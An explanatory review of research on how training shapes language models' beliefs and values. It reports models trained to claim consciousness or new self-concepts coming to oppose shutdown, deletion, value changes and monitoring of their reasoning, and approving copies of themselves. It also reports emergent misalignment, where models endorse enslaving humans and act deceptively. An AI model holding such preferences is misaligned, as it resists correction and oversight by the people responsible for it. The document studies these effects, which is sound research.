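GPT-4.1 could have learned the value in line 1 from human writing, since many people think that conscious beings deserve moral consideration. The 600 examples supplied the bridging fact in line 2. The argument is valid, and if GPT-4.1 formed its new preferences this way, they are no stranger than a judgment about castrating piglets that follows from caring about animals.

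The commenter tested the idea by asking the original GPT-4.1 to imagine a new kind of AI that is known to be conscious, and to rate 20 features of that AI's situation from −5 (bad) to 5 (good). The ratings correlated at 0.77 with the results of the training experiment. The table compares some of the ratings with the effects that Chua and colleagues reported.

| Question about a conscious AI | Rating by untrained GPT-4.1 | What training did to GPT-4.1's own preference |
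|---|---|---|
| Changing its values and persona without its input | −5 | Among the strongest shifts, against |
| Deleting its parameters | −4 | Among the strongest shifts, against |
| Shutting it down to free computing power | −4 | Among the strongest shifts, against |
| Giving it more autonomy | +4 | Among the strongest shifts, in favour |
| Letting it keep memories between conversations | +3 | Shift in favour |
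| Monitoring its written reasoning | −2 | Among the strongest shifts, against |
| Giving it a physical body | +2 | No clear change |
| Red-teaming it | 0 | No clear change |

The untrained model's neutral view of red-teaming is consistent with the lack of change after training. Its initial views fit the training effects less well for monitoring and for having a physical body. GPT-4.1 rated both only 2 points from neutral, but training strongly affected its view of monitoring and had no clear effect on its wish for a body.

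Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that the ratings account for:

0.77² = 0.59

The ratings leave about 41% of the variation unexplained, but this figure is uncertain because there were only 20 questions. Treating the questions as a random sample gives a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.90 for the correlation, so the ratings might account for anywhere from 25% to 82% of the variation.

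The commenter called this a low-effort experiment. It used one prompt and one answer from GPT-4.1, so random variation in that answer may explain part of the remaining 41%. The test also didn't have GPT-4.1 rate the same items for an AI that isn't conscious, a comparison that could have weakened the result. For example, GPT-4.1 gave +4 to a conscious AI that genuinely cares about humans, but it might give any AI the same rating. Both sets of ratings are needed to show how much depends on consciousness.

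The correlation is good evidence that most of the preferences came from material GPT-4.1 had already learned, but it doesn't show whether the model reasoned from that material or associated one idea with another. Repeating the test more carefully wouldn't settle this. If GPT-4.1 had learned from hundreds of stories in which conscious machines dread deletion, that association could lower its rating for deleting a conscious AI and also make it object to its own deletion after it was trained to claim consciousness, without any argument connecting the two.

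### The authors' replies

Chua agreed that most of the preferences were expected. The study had called them "new" only because the original GPT-4.1 didn't express them, and Chua accepted that they came from pretraining. But Chua also pointed out that models differ. Claude Opus 4.0 and the trained DeepSeek model both talk less about wanting autonomy than the trained GPT-4.1 does, although training had weaker effects on DeepSeek overall. If all these models were applying a common view of how to treat conscious AIs, one would expect their preferences to be more alike.

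The commenter replied that models may start from different moral views, and that Claude gave somewhat different ratings when the commenter asked it the same questions. This reply is fair and suggests a better test. If each model reasons from its own values, its ratings before training should predict its shifts better than another model's ratings do.

Chua also asked why GPT-4.1 was friendly after being trained to claim consciousness, when its training text contains so many hostile conscious machines. The question follows naturally from the persona selection account of Marks and colleagues, in which a model draws on characters from its training text. The commenter thought that GPT-4.1 had kept its usual character and preferences and gained one new belief. The trained model's continued helpfulness fits that explanation well, but the model could also have drawn on the friendly conscious machines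 in fiction.

Another participant suspected the style of the training answers was responsible. The 600 answers didn't sound like GPT-4.1, and training a model on unfamiliar text might cause unusually broad changes. Chua then trained the model on the same number of replies in its own style, with the same settings. The preferences shifted even more, so an unfamiliar style can't be the explanation.

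Chua suspected that the replies had a larger effect because they were longer and said much more about consciousness and emotions. That would fit either account, since more talk of consciousness might make the model more committed to "I am a conscious AI" or strengthen its association between itself and everything that people write about conscious machines. Longer replies could also teach a preference directly, a risk Chua had mentioned earlier in the discussion, if one of them says that the model feels angry about shutdown.

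### A familiar character

The models may also be role-playing. A third commenter argued that human writing already contains a well-defined character, the conscious AI, who wants independence, fears deletion and resents surveillance. Saying "I am conscious" might lead a model to adopt the whole character. In support, the commenter noted that a prompt has similar effects to training and that the model's behaviour changed less than its statements.

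The prompt explicitly asked GPT-4.1 to act, so its stronger effect shows that role-play can produce these preferences. It doesn't show that the trained model was also playing a role. Testing that would require other experiments, such as asking the model to step out of character and checking whether the preferences remain. The modest changes in behaviour are also ambiguous, because a person can dislike a company's monitoring policy and still do good work there.

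Chua proposed an experiment that could help distinguish argument from association. Researchers could train a model to value the privacy of its reasoning, without mentioning consciousness, and then ask whether it is conscious. The argument works in only one direction, because even if every conscious being deserves privacy, it doesn't follow that everything that wants privacy is conscious. An association can work in both directions, just as koalas can bring eucalyptus to mind and vice versa. If the model started claiming to be conscious, association or role-play would therefore be a more likely explanation than argument.

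The participant who raised the question of style also doubted some of the statistics. Chua and colleagues measured behaviour partly through long conversations run by an automated auditor, which can turn out differently each time. The participant objected that the error bars rested on only six observations and reflected differences between training runs but not between repeated audits of the same model. Six results are enough to calculate a 95% interval, but it has to be wide, about 2.6 standard errors on either side of the average compared with about 2 for a large sample. The participant recommended running each audit 30 times, including on the untrained model.

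This matters most for the findings on attitudes to safety research, which depend heavily on GPT-4.1. The same commenter noted that the DeepSeek model showed almost no effect on most of these topics in the audits, apart from its attitude to deception during testing. The shifts on shutdown and autonomy have broader support, since *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026) also describes the overall effect as largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in the two open models.

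### Changing what "I" means

Deletion sounds bad for almost any conscious being, so it is hard to tell whether a model that objects to it is reasoning or making an association. A better test would use a self-description under which deletion is sometimes harmless. Hao and Ho (2026) did this in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* by teaching models different answers to what "I" refers to.

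Hao and Ho fine-tuned five open models, making a separate copy of each for five different answers to the question of what the model is. One copy learned that it is its parameters, wherever they are stored, and that it ends when no copy of them exists. Another learned that it is the process currently running, and that it ends when the process does, even if someone later replays the same conversation. The other three learned that they are their whole family of models, their goal and their preferences, respectively. Each copy was trained on 1,200 short dialogues. Hao and Ho had another AI model check that none of the dialogues expressed a wish, an intention, a value judgement or a claim to be conscious.

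In one set of scenarios, a maintainer proposed to permanently end one of these five things and leave the rest alone. Each copy refused more often when the proposal threatened whatever it had learned to call "I". The increase was 45 percentage points for parameters, 52 for the running process, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. When the proposal threatened something else, refusals fell in 14 of the 20 combinations of copy and threat, so the training hadn't made the models more defensive in general.

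Hao and Ho then had the maintainer propose to shut down the model's current deployment, delete its parameters and give its work to a replacement. The replacement was an identical deployment running elsewhere in one version and an unrelated model in the other.

| What the model had learned to call "I" | Approved replacement by an identical deployment | Approved replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
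| No special training | 47% | 58% |
| Its parameters | 74% | 18% |
| Its running process | 11% | 5% |
| Its model family | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 84% | 13% |

The models that identified with their parameters had resisted losing them to an unrelated replacement, but usually accepted the deletion of their copy when an identical one survived. The models that identified with the running process refused both proposals, because the process would end either way. We would expect this behavior from a model that starts with its definition of "I", works out whether that thing will survive, and prefers that it does. An association between deletion and resistance doesn't explain these choices, since both proposals deleted the same parameters. The prediction is less clear for models that identified with their family or goal, because other systems could carry these on after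 an unrelated replacement.

The training never said that survival is good, so the models must have added that value. They may have learned it by association, because the definitions used phrases such as "You end when", and people usually write about someone's end as a bad thing. The models could then have reasoned from that value to the particular choices.

Other results went beyond what the definitions support. When the models had to choose what to carry over to a second deployment, those that identified with their family put an archive of old versions first 55 percentage points more often, although the family would continue without the archive. Hao and Ho also proposed to the models making an extra copy that would bring no benefit. Untrained models approved copying themselves 15% of the time, while models whose "I" could exist in several places at once did so 42% to 53% of the time. A definition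 that allows for many copies doesn't imply that more copies are better. Approval for copying an unrelated system also rose, from 0% to between 13% and 29%, although no belief about oneself supports that.

Models that identified with their running process showed the clearest sign of something cruder than reasoning. When they prepared training data for a successor, 69% of their answers gave extra weight to examples teaching the successor that it is its own running process. No successor could be the same process, so this did not help them survive. They may simply have favoured the material most like their own training.

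So the study found good evidence of reasoning about survival, along with some preferences less closely tied to that reasoning. It relied on hypothetical multiple-choice questions, and Hao and Ho trained each copy only once. Still, across the five models, 72 of the 75 comparisons concerning the models' own "I" went in the predicted direction.

### Minds in animals, televisions and vampires

If a model reasons from "I am conscious", some of its factual views might reasonably change. The claim would be strong evidence that similar chatbots are conscious. It might also make consciousness in simple animals slightly more probable, by suggesting that consciousness doesn't require a human brain. But it should have almost no effect on whether the model thinks a television feels emotions, and none on whether it thinks vampires exist.

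Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, made three small models claim consciousness by changing their internal activity. The models were Llama 3 8B from Meta and two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Using examples released by Chua and colleagues, Kim and colleagues recorded each model's activity on text that affirmed its consciousness and on text that denied it. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction:

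v = (average when affirming − average when denying) / length of that difference

While the model was answering new questions, they added a multiple of this direction to its activity x at one layer:

x′ = x + c × v

This is called steering, and c sets its strength. Kim and colleagues chose settings partly because they raised the model's ratings of its own consciousness, so that increase followed from their choice. The finding was that its other answers changed too. The researchers asked the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how far various things have minds, feelings, intentions and free will, and compared its ratings with a survey of 500 Americans.

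| Rated thing | Before steering | After steering | People's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology, such as televisions and cars | 1.88 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Nature, such as mountains and the wind | 2.26 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.11 | not asked |

Removing the effects of the models' safety training also raised the ratings for everything except humans, though by less.

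Kim and colleagues conclude that teaching a model to deny its own consciousness may also lead it to underestimate animals' minds. That would be a serious side effect, especially for a model that advises people about animal welfare. But although the paper's title says that steering "restores human beliefs", the ratings moved closer to people's only for animals. For technology, the models' average had almost matched the human one, and steering moved it 5 points away. (The original match was partly an accident of averaging, because Llama rated technology at 4.84 and the larger Gemma model at 0.01.)

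After steering, the models rated everything at around 7, whether it was a cheetah, a car or a human being. Their ratings also converged for 13 supernatural or disputed phenomena, on a scale from 0 ("definitely does not exist") to 3 ("definitely does exist"). The average rose from 1.20 to 2.11, and adding the reported change to each starting score puts all 13 between 2.05 and 2.16. The rating for vampires rose from 0.84 to 2.12, and the rating for hypnotism, which does exist, rose from 1.82 to 2.11. Ratings this uniform aren't inferences from the model's own consciousness.

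The steering may have made the models more inclined to affirm whatever the question suggested. The steering direction comes from subtracting denials from affirmations, so it could contain a general tendency to affirm as well as the idea of consciousness. Researchers could check this by asking a steered model to what extent a television has lungs. Kim and colleagues compared mental properties with physical ones such as durability when they studied how training changes the directions inside Llama, but not when they steered the models' answers. They also say that their study doesn't establish whether the models' claims about themselves caused the other changes.

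Professed belief in God rose less, from 4.58 to 5.01 on a scale from 1 to 6, and one of the three models didn't change. Steering had a larger effect on belief in life after death. On a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes), the models' average rose from −0.73 to +0.53, close to Americans' average of +0.61.

Over 95 survey questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom, the models' answers became more like people's. Kim and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the proportions of people and models that choose each answer k:

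divergence = Σ p_people(k) × ln[p_people(k) / p_model(k)]

The divergence is 0 when the proportions are identical, and it is large when a model almost never gives an answer that many people give. If 70% of people say yes to a question, a model that says yes 99% of the time has a divergence of 0.78, while one that answers at random has a divergence of only 0.08. Steering could therefore make the models look more human just by making their answers more varied, even if they were no better at representing what people believe.

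As a side effect, steering lowered accuracy from 40.5% by 6.8 percentage points on a test of what characters in a story believe about one another's beliefs. The drop was statistically significant and doesn't fit the claim that steering leaves social reasoning intact. Scores on another test of reasoning about minds, and on a test of general knowledge, didn't change significantly.

Encouraging a model to express feelings may also affect its accuracy on unrelated facts. Ishikawa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward five small models for answering questions about feelings, selfhood and death as a person might. They also trained copies to do the opposite. The human-like models did worse on a test of common misconceptions, but better on questions designed to provoke sycophancy. Because the study compared two sets of trained models, it can't show whether expressing feelings made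 one set less truthful or suppressing them made the other more so. It also can't show whether claims about feelings lead to a wish to survive, because its rewards encouraged that wish directly.

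## Can example replies teach a model the belief behind them?

The models that learned to claim consciousness were trained on examples that contained that claim many times. Training examples can also leave a belief or value unstated and contain only the replies that someone who holds it would give. A model trained on such examples may start to reply as if it shared that belief or value, even on subjects the examples don't cover.

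In *Weird Generalization* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the user asked for a species of bird and the reply gave an obsolete nineteenth-century name. Afterwards the model behaved as if it were still the nineteenth century. Although the examples mentioned neither inventions nor states, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states.

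### Fit and prior probability

Betley and colleagues explain this result with probabilities. Think of training as a choice between hypotheses about what kind of speaker the assistant is. It might be the same modern assistant as before. It might speak from the nineteenth century on every subject, or it might do so only when someone asks about birds. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis H after training:

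P(H | examples) ∝ P(examples | H) × P(H)

The first factor is the fit, meaning how probable the examples would be if H were true. The second is the prior, meaning how probable H was before the model saw any examples.

Suppose that before training, the modern assistant is a million times as likely as the speaker who is old-fashioned only about birds, and the speaker who is old-fashioned about everything is a hundred times as likely as the birds-only one. Suppose also that either old-fashioned speaker is ten times as likely as the modern assistant to use each old bird name.

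| Old bird names seen | Modern assistant | Old-fashioned on every subject | Old-fashioned on birds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 4 | 49.75% | 49.75% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

After four examples, the broad hypothesis is as likely as the modern assistant, and after eight it has nearly all the probability. The narrow hypothesis fits every example as well as the broad one does, so it stays a hundred times less likely however many bird names the model sees. Only a different kind of example can change that ratio. If a modern answer to a question about inventions is ten times as likely under the narrow hypothesis as under the broad one, two such answers would make the hypotheses equally likely, and four would make the narrow one a hundred times more likely.

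Betley and colleagues suggest that the broad hypothesis starts with a higher prior because GPT-4.1's pretraining data contained many nineteenth-century speakers, but none who became one only when birds came up. The broad lesson may also require a smaller change to the model's parameters. They point to work by Turner and others on models trained to give harmful medical advice, in which the narrow version of the bad behaviour needed larger parameter changes to fit the examples equally well. Nobody had run the same test on the bird names, and Betley and colleagues present their account as an explanation after the fact. The account is also partly an analogy, because training adjusts parameters to reduce prediction errors and doesn't involve an explicit list of hypotheses.

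There is some direct evidence that pretraining text sets the prior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI. Adding more synthetic documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened this effect but didn't remove it.

Training a model to write in an old-fashioned style doesn't always give it old-fashioned beliefs. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on astronomy texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model's style became more speculative and hedging, but explicitly Earth-centred statements remained rare, at 1.9% of its outputs compared with 3.3% before. When the researchers trained a Qwen model on the same texts, premodern styles of explanation rose from about 31% to 65% of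 outputs, and Earth-centred claims rose from about 8% to between 14% and 16%. They believe Qwen had already learned both the styles and the claims in pretraining. In both models, the style changed more than the cosmology, possibly because the texts gave the models far more practice in the style.

### From insecure code to harmful attitudes

The best-known case of this kind concerns values. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans, all in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. A later study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that training on secure code didn't produce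 it.

The persona selection account of Marks and colleagues offers an explanation for why training on flawed code could lead a model to endorse enslaving humanity, even though no argument connects the two. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's software is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, so each example makes the model more likely to adopt a less pleasant character. Such characters also tend to hold other harmful views.

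One control experiment supports this account. When the researchers gave the insecure code an innocent purpose, such as a class on computer security, the broad misalignment didn't appear. The model still trained on flawed code, but a helpful assistant would also write such code for that purpose. The examples therefore fit the ordinary assistant, which already had the highest prior. Marks and colleagues describe how developers can do this deliberately by rewriting the user's message so that it openly asks for the bad behaviour, a technique they call inoculation prompting.

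### Everyday reactions written from one belief

Researchers noticed these effects first and explained them later. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead begins with a theory that predicts where a belief should spread. The theory is Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that a person's core beliefs about themselves shape their immediate thoughts, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and how they cope.

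The study used six core beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. "I am incapable" is a factual claim that could be tested, but "I am worthless" is closer to a value because it concerns how much a person matters.

GPT-4o wrote the training replies. Given an everyday situation, such as a late bus, and a question like "What went through your mind?", it wrote a brief reaction for a person holding each belief. Someone who feels incapable might think they planned the journey badly, and someone who feels unlovable might think nobody will wait for them. Each belief had about 343 replies, and the situations and questions were the same across beliefs. Words that name the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of replies. Wu and colleagues then trained six versions of each of ten open models, one per belief. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and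 Gemma families and had 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

To measure the result, clinicians wrote an inventory of 96 items. Each item contains a situation, a question and six replies, one for each belief. Nine clinically trained raters who hadn't seen the key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. The items cover eight levels of Beck's model, with twelve items per level. The training replies were immediate thoughts, which are one of these levels, and they overlapped with two others. The main results therefore come from the remaining five: statements about oneself, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events.

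The models didn't write answers. The researchers calculated how probable each of the six replies was, token by token, and took the average:

score(reply) = (1/n) × Σ log P(token t | situation, question, earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the reply, and dividing by it keeps long replies from scoring lower just because they are long. The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice.

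Before training, a model chose any given belief on 10 of the 60 untrained items on average. After training, it chose the trained belief on 19 to 24 of them, depending on the model. This rise of 14 to 24 percentage points appeared in all ten models and at each of the five levels, though the models still chose other replies on most items.

### Belief, wording or gloom

A model might choose the "incapable" reply because it resembles sentences from training. None of the inventory's 576 replies appeared word for word in the training text, and only 1.7% shared a run of five words with it. Resemblance still mattered, as choices shifted by 39 points on the third of items where the matching reply stood out most for its similarity to the training text. But they also shifted by 15 points on the third where it stood out least. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on only the half of the sentences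 from which the belief was hardest to guess, its choices shifted by 17.4 points, compared with 21.7 for the easier half.

The model seems to have learned the specific beliefs, not just a general tone. Across the six beliefs, the trained one made up 46% to 52% of choices with the same tone. If training on "incapable" had only made the model gloomier, it would have chosen "worthless" and "unlovable" just as often, and "incapable" would have made up a third of its negative choices. The exception was training on "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" by 13.7 points and choices of "unlovable" by only 9.5. Among the negative beliefs, the clinicians had also confused these two most often.

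Whether a reply was positive or negative still predicted 30% of the variation in how a new model's preferences changed, and adding the specific belief raised this to 40%. Adding the opposite belief raised it to 42%, because models trained on "incapable" also came to prefer "capable" over other positive replies. Wu and colleagues take this as support for Beck's division of beliefs into three areas. We would also expect this result if training partly made competence a more prominent topic, whichever view of it the model had learned.

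Training on emotionally neutral replies to the same situations didn't reproduce the full shift. It raised how often the models chose "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, and training on "worthy" itself added another 5 to 17 points.

In a further check, the researchers scored each reply after the request "Say something." and subtracted that score from the one it had received in its situation. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief over others with the same tone. Most of the change therefore came from the model becoming more likely to produce such replies whatever it was asked. This could reflect a deep conviction that one is incapable, which people carry from one situation to the next, or a learned tendency towards a certain kind of sentence.

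### Whose reactions they are

Wu and colleagues also presented the same sentences in four ways. This table gives the resulting shifts at the untrained levels, in percentage points.

| How the sentences appeared in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| The thoughts of somebody called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
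| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Of the four texts, Qwen3-8B learned to predict the worksheet best, yet the belief spread least from it, so the weaker effect doesn't mean the model learned the sentences badly. In terms of fit and prior, a worksheet gives the model another explanation for the sentences. Worksheet writers include examples of thoughts they don't share, just as computer security teachers write insecure code. But presenting the code as teaching material removed emergent misalignment, while the worksheet left more than half of the belief's spread in place.

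Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam somewhat more than their judgements about themselves, and models trained on their own replies did the reverse, but the two patterns differed by only 2 to 4 points. Judgements about Jordan, who did not appear in training, changed nearly as much as the models' judgements about themselves. A model that learned "I am incapable" also learned to expect much the same of a stranger, so the belief wasn't only about the model.

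Replacing some of the replies with ones written from other negative beliefs also weakened the specific shift, and did so more than replacing them with neutral ones. This is to be expected if the replies serve as evidence of the speaker's belief. A neutral reply is weak evidence of which belief the speaker holds, while a reply written from a different belief is evidence that no single belief lies behind them all.

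### Why self-doubt leads to "I don't know"

The behavioural tests matter more here than the inventory, because a preference for certain sentences wouldn't obviously change how a model answers a quiz. Wu and colleagues gave three of the models 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and added "I don't know" as an option. They then looked only at questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version had answered correctly without that option. In Qwen3-8B, the incapable version gave "I don't know" an average probability of 20.3%, and the capable version 3.6%. In Gemma 4 E4B, the figures were 14.7% and 3.6%. Across five pairs of versions, the incapable one was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose "I don't know".

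The two versions had about the same knowledge, since their scores differed by at most 2.2 percentage points without the extra option. The incapable version wasn't copying a phrase either, because "I don't know" appeared in only 4 of its 343 training replies. The phrase appeared in 5 of the replies written from "worthless", yet those replies had a smaller effect on the test.

The obvious explanation uses a decision threshold. If answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence, a model that puts its chance of being right at 70% should answer, and one that knows just as much but puts it at 40% should decline. The belief "I am incapable" is a false bridging fact that lowers the model's estimate of its chance of being right without changing what it knows about the question.

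This explanation seems incomplete. In Llama 3.1 8B, the worthless version's stated confidence was about 2.4 points below the worthy version's on a scale from 1 to 9, and the incapable version's was about 2.3 points below the capable version's. Yet "worthless" raised the probability of "I don't know" by only about 3 percentage points across all the questions, while "incapable" raised it by 7 to 9. Low confidence alone can't account for that difference. Beck's theory specifically links believing oneself incapable to giving up on tasks, and the models may have learned that link from how people with this belief write and behave.

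Researchers had predicted this effect before running the test. They had also predicted that the worthless versions would be less likely to state a need of their own, such as rest or fair treatment. Both predictions held in every set of models, although in Gemma 4 E4B the other negative beliefs also made "I don't know" replies considerably more common. Several of the study's 17 behavioural measures followed the general tone of the beliefs rather than the specific belief. One measure went against the prediction, with models trained on positive beliefs accepting unfavourable divisions in a negotiation more often.

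None of this resembled emergent misalignment. The Llama versions trained on the six beliefs gave harmful answers to at most 1 in 800 of the questions researchers use to detect it. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice did so 9% to 17% of the time.

### The same belief given in a prompt

A developer could also write the belief into a prompt. Wu and colleagues tried a one-sentence statement, a longer description of a person with the belief, and that description followed by 8 to 32 of the training examples. Each model's most effective prompt shifted its choices at the untrained levels by 7 to 21 points, compared with 14 to 24 points from training. Prompts also reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The figures below are the percentage-point increases in the probability of "I don't know" when a model believes it is incapable rather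 than capable.

| Model | Belief from training | Belief from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8 | 2.5 to 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 0.7 to 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 to 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 4.4 to 8.5 |

Training isn't always more effective than prompting. On this task, only training worked in Qwen3-8B, but in Qwen3.5-9B most of the prompts worked at least as well as training.

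Training and prompting may still work differently. In one analysis, Wu and colleagues controlled for how similar each reply was in meaning to the replies that express the belief. The belief still predicted the trained models' choices, but in models given a description of it in a prompt, its effect fell from 0.28 to 0.02. A prompted model may therefore choose mostly by matching the description, which named some of the patterns that the inventory measures. The analysis was exploratory, and the estimate for the trained models is imprecise, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.78.

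A trained belief also partly persists outside the setting in which the model learned it. During training, the system prompt described the models as ordinary people talking with a counsellor. With no system prompt, or with one that described them as helpful assistants, the shift was 44% to 88% as large as with the training prompt.

### Predicting how far the lesson spreads

Wu and colleagues knew where to look from Beck's theory because psychologists had already studied which reactions go with which beliefs. No such theory exists for most training data, and Betley and colleagues offer no general rule for predicting what a model will learn from a narrow set of examples. Researchers can't predict much with the fit-and-prior account until they can measure the priors.

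In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which prompts would bring out harmful replies after a model was trained on bad advice or insecure code. Before this training, they recorded the model's internal activity on the training examples and on 822 ordinary user prompts, and measured how far each prompt lay from the average training example. After the training, they had GPT-5.4 rate how evil the model's replies were. Prompts that lay further away tended to get less evil replies. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 for the models before this training. These figures are based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using whichever layer of the network gave the best result, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

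Li and colleagues argue that this refutes the persona explanation. When they prompted a model to play an evil character, its replies were no more evil for nearby prompts than for distant ones. Examples written as code also produced about half as much misalignment as examples with the same content written as advice. These results are strong evidence against a complete change of character. They are weaker evidence against the fit-and-prior account, which allows for hypotheses between the broadest and the narrowest, such as a speaker who is harmful mainly when people ask for advice. Marks and colleagues don't claim a complete change either, only that each example makes the assistant more like a certain sort of character.

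Can a developer keep the lesson narrow by training differently? Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules, and found no strong run that learned the narrow task as well while staying better behaved elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that may explain this failure. They trained five models to give unsafe advice, or to flatter the user, on one subject and measured how often each model did the same on other subjects. The two rates fell close to a line:

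Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6 for medical and home-repair questions. The predicted rate of unsafe repair advice is then 31% for a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time, and 61% for one that does so 90% of the time.

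Common training choices, such as the learning rate or the length of training, moved models along the line but hardly changed the line itself. They reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to all five models, it explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 pairs of subjects they plotted. Predicting a model left out of the fit was harder, with the line explaining a median of 94% of the variation for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16 on one pair of subjects, while the other models ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

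Training only the last few layers did change the line, at least for unsafe advice. A model could then learn the bad medical advice while giving less unsafe advice on other subjects. But flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. To use the method, a developer must also already know which trait to look for and have measured other models on the same pair of subjects.

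### Predicting whether a lesson stays with its prompt

Example replies usually come with a system prompt, and a lesson can stay tied to that prompt or escape from it. A case at OpenAI shows how it can escape. Training had rewarded metaphors about creatures when the chatbot had a nerdy persona, and goblins then turned up in conversations where they didn't belong. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated this by training models to mention goblins, and also trained others to flatter users, cheat on coding tests or reason more briefly. They used 15 system prompts, four behaviours and two models, which made 120 trained versions. For each one they calculated

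narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Zhao and colleagues predicted that a lesson spreads more when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to its default persona. They measured this closeness from the model's internal activity before training. Lessons did spread less when the prompt put the model further from its default, with an average correlation between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Distance therefore accounts for about 52% and 35% of the variation. Zhao and colleagues say that developers can use distance to rank prompts by how well they will contain a behaviour, but not to predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

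They also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model to reply under a "playful mentor" prompt just as it would with no system prompt, then trained it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero, meaning the model cheated about as often under other prompts.

When Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", they limited the habit's spread to other prompts by also training on replies that the original model had given without a system prompt. With these added, the share of replies mentioning goblins fell from 39% to 4% under other prompts and rose slightly, from 56% to 63%, under the training prompt. The added replies fitted a speaker who mentions goblins only under one prompt much better than one who mentions them everywhere, much as a few modern answers to other questions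 favored the narrow hypothesis in the bird-name arithmetic.

### Predicting the lesson itself

These methods all start from a behaviour someone has already identified. It is harder to read a set of examples and predict what they will teach. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 6,575 sets for testing this. They used automated searches to find sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that would each give a small Qwen model one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting as if it were the nineteenth century. One set contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Most of the sets (72%) had their effect on all five other models the researchers tried.

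Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the sets and choose which of eight behaviours each would produce. Many sets produced several of them, so a random choice would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because 67% of the sets made models resist shutdown, so always choosing that answer would have beaten the researchers. Counting only the behaviour each set was designed to produce avoids this problem. The researchers then scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

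The test is harder than ordinary training data because the search favoured sets whose effects other models had failed to predict. A model that can name the hidden lesson more than half the time could be a useful check before training. It may also have an advantage over human readers under the fit-and-prior account, because it learned from much the same kind of text as the models being trained and so may have similar priors.

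Some of the sets had their effect the first time but not when Ye and colleagues trained the same model on them again. The outcome for those sets depends partly on chance during training, so even a careful reader could not predict it reliably.

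## Do written reasons make a trained value generalise further?

Training examples often fit more than one lesson, so some developers also write down the one they intend. Suppose every example recommends pain relief for piglets. A model could learn to give that advice out of concern for suffering, to follow farming regulations, or to protect the farm's reputation. If no regulation covered crabs and no customer worried about them, only concern for suffering would be a reason to recommend pain relief for them. If the model had first read documents in which AI assistants recommend pain relief because suffering matters, the same examples might teach it a concern that extends to crabs.

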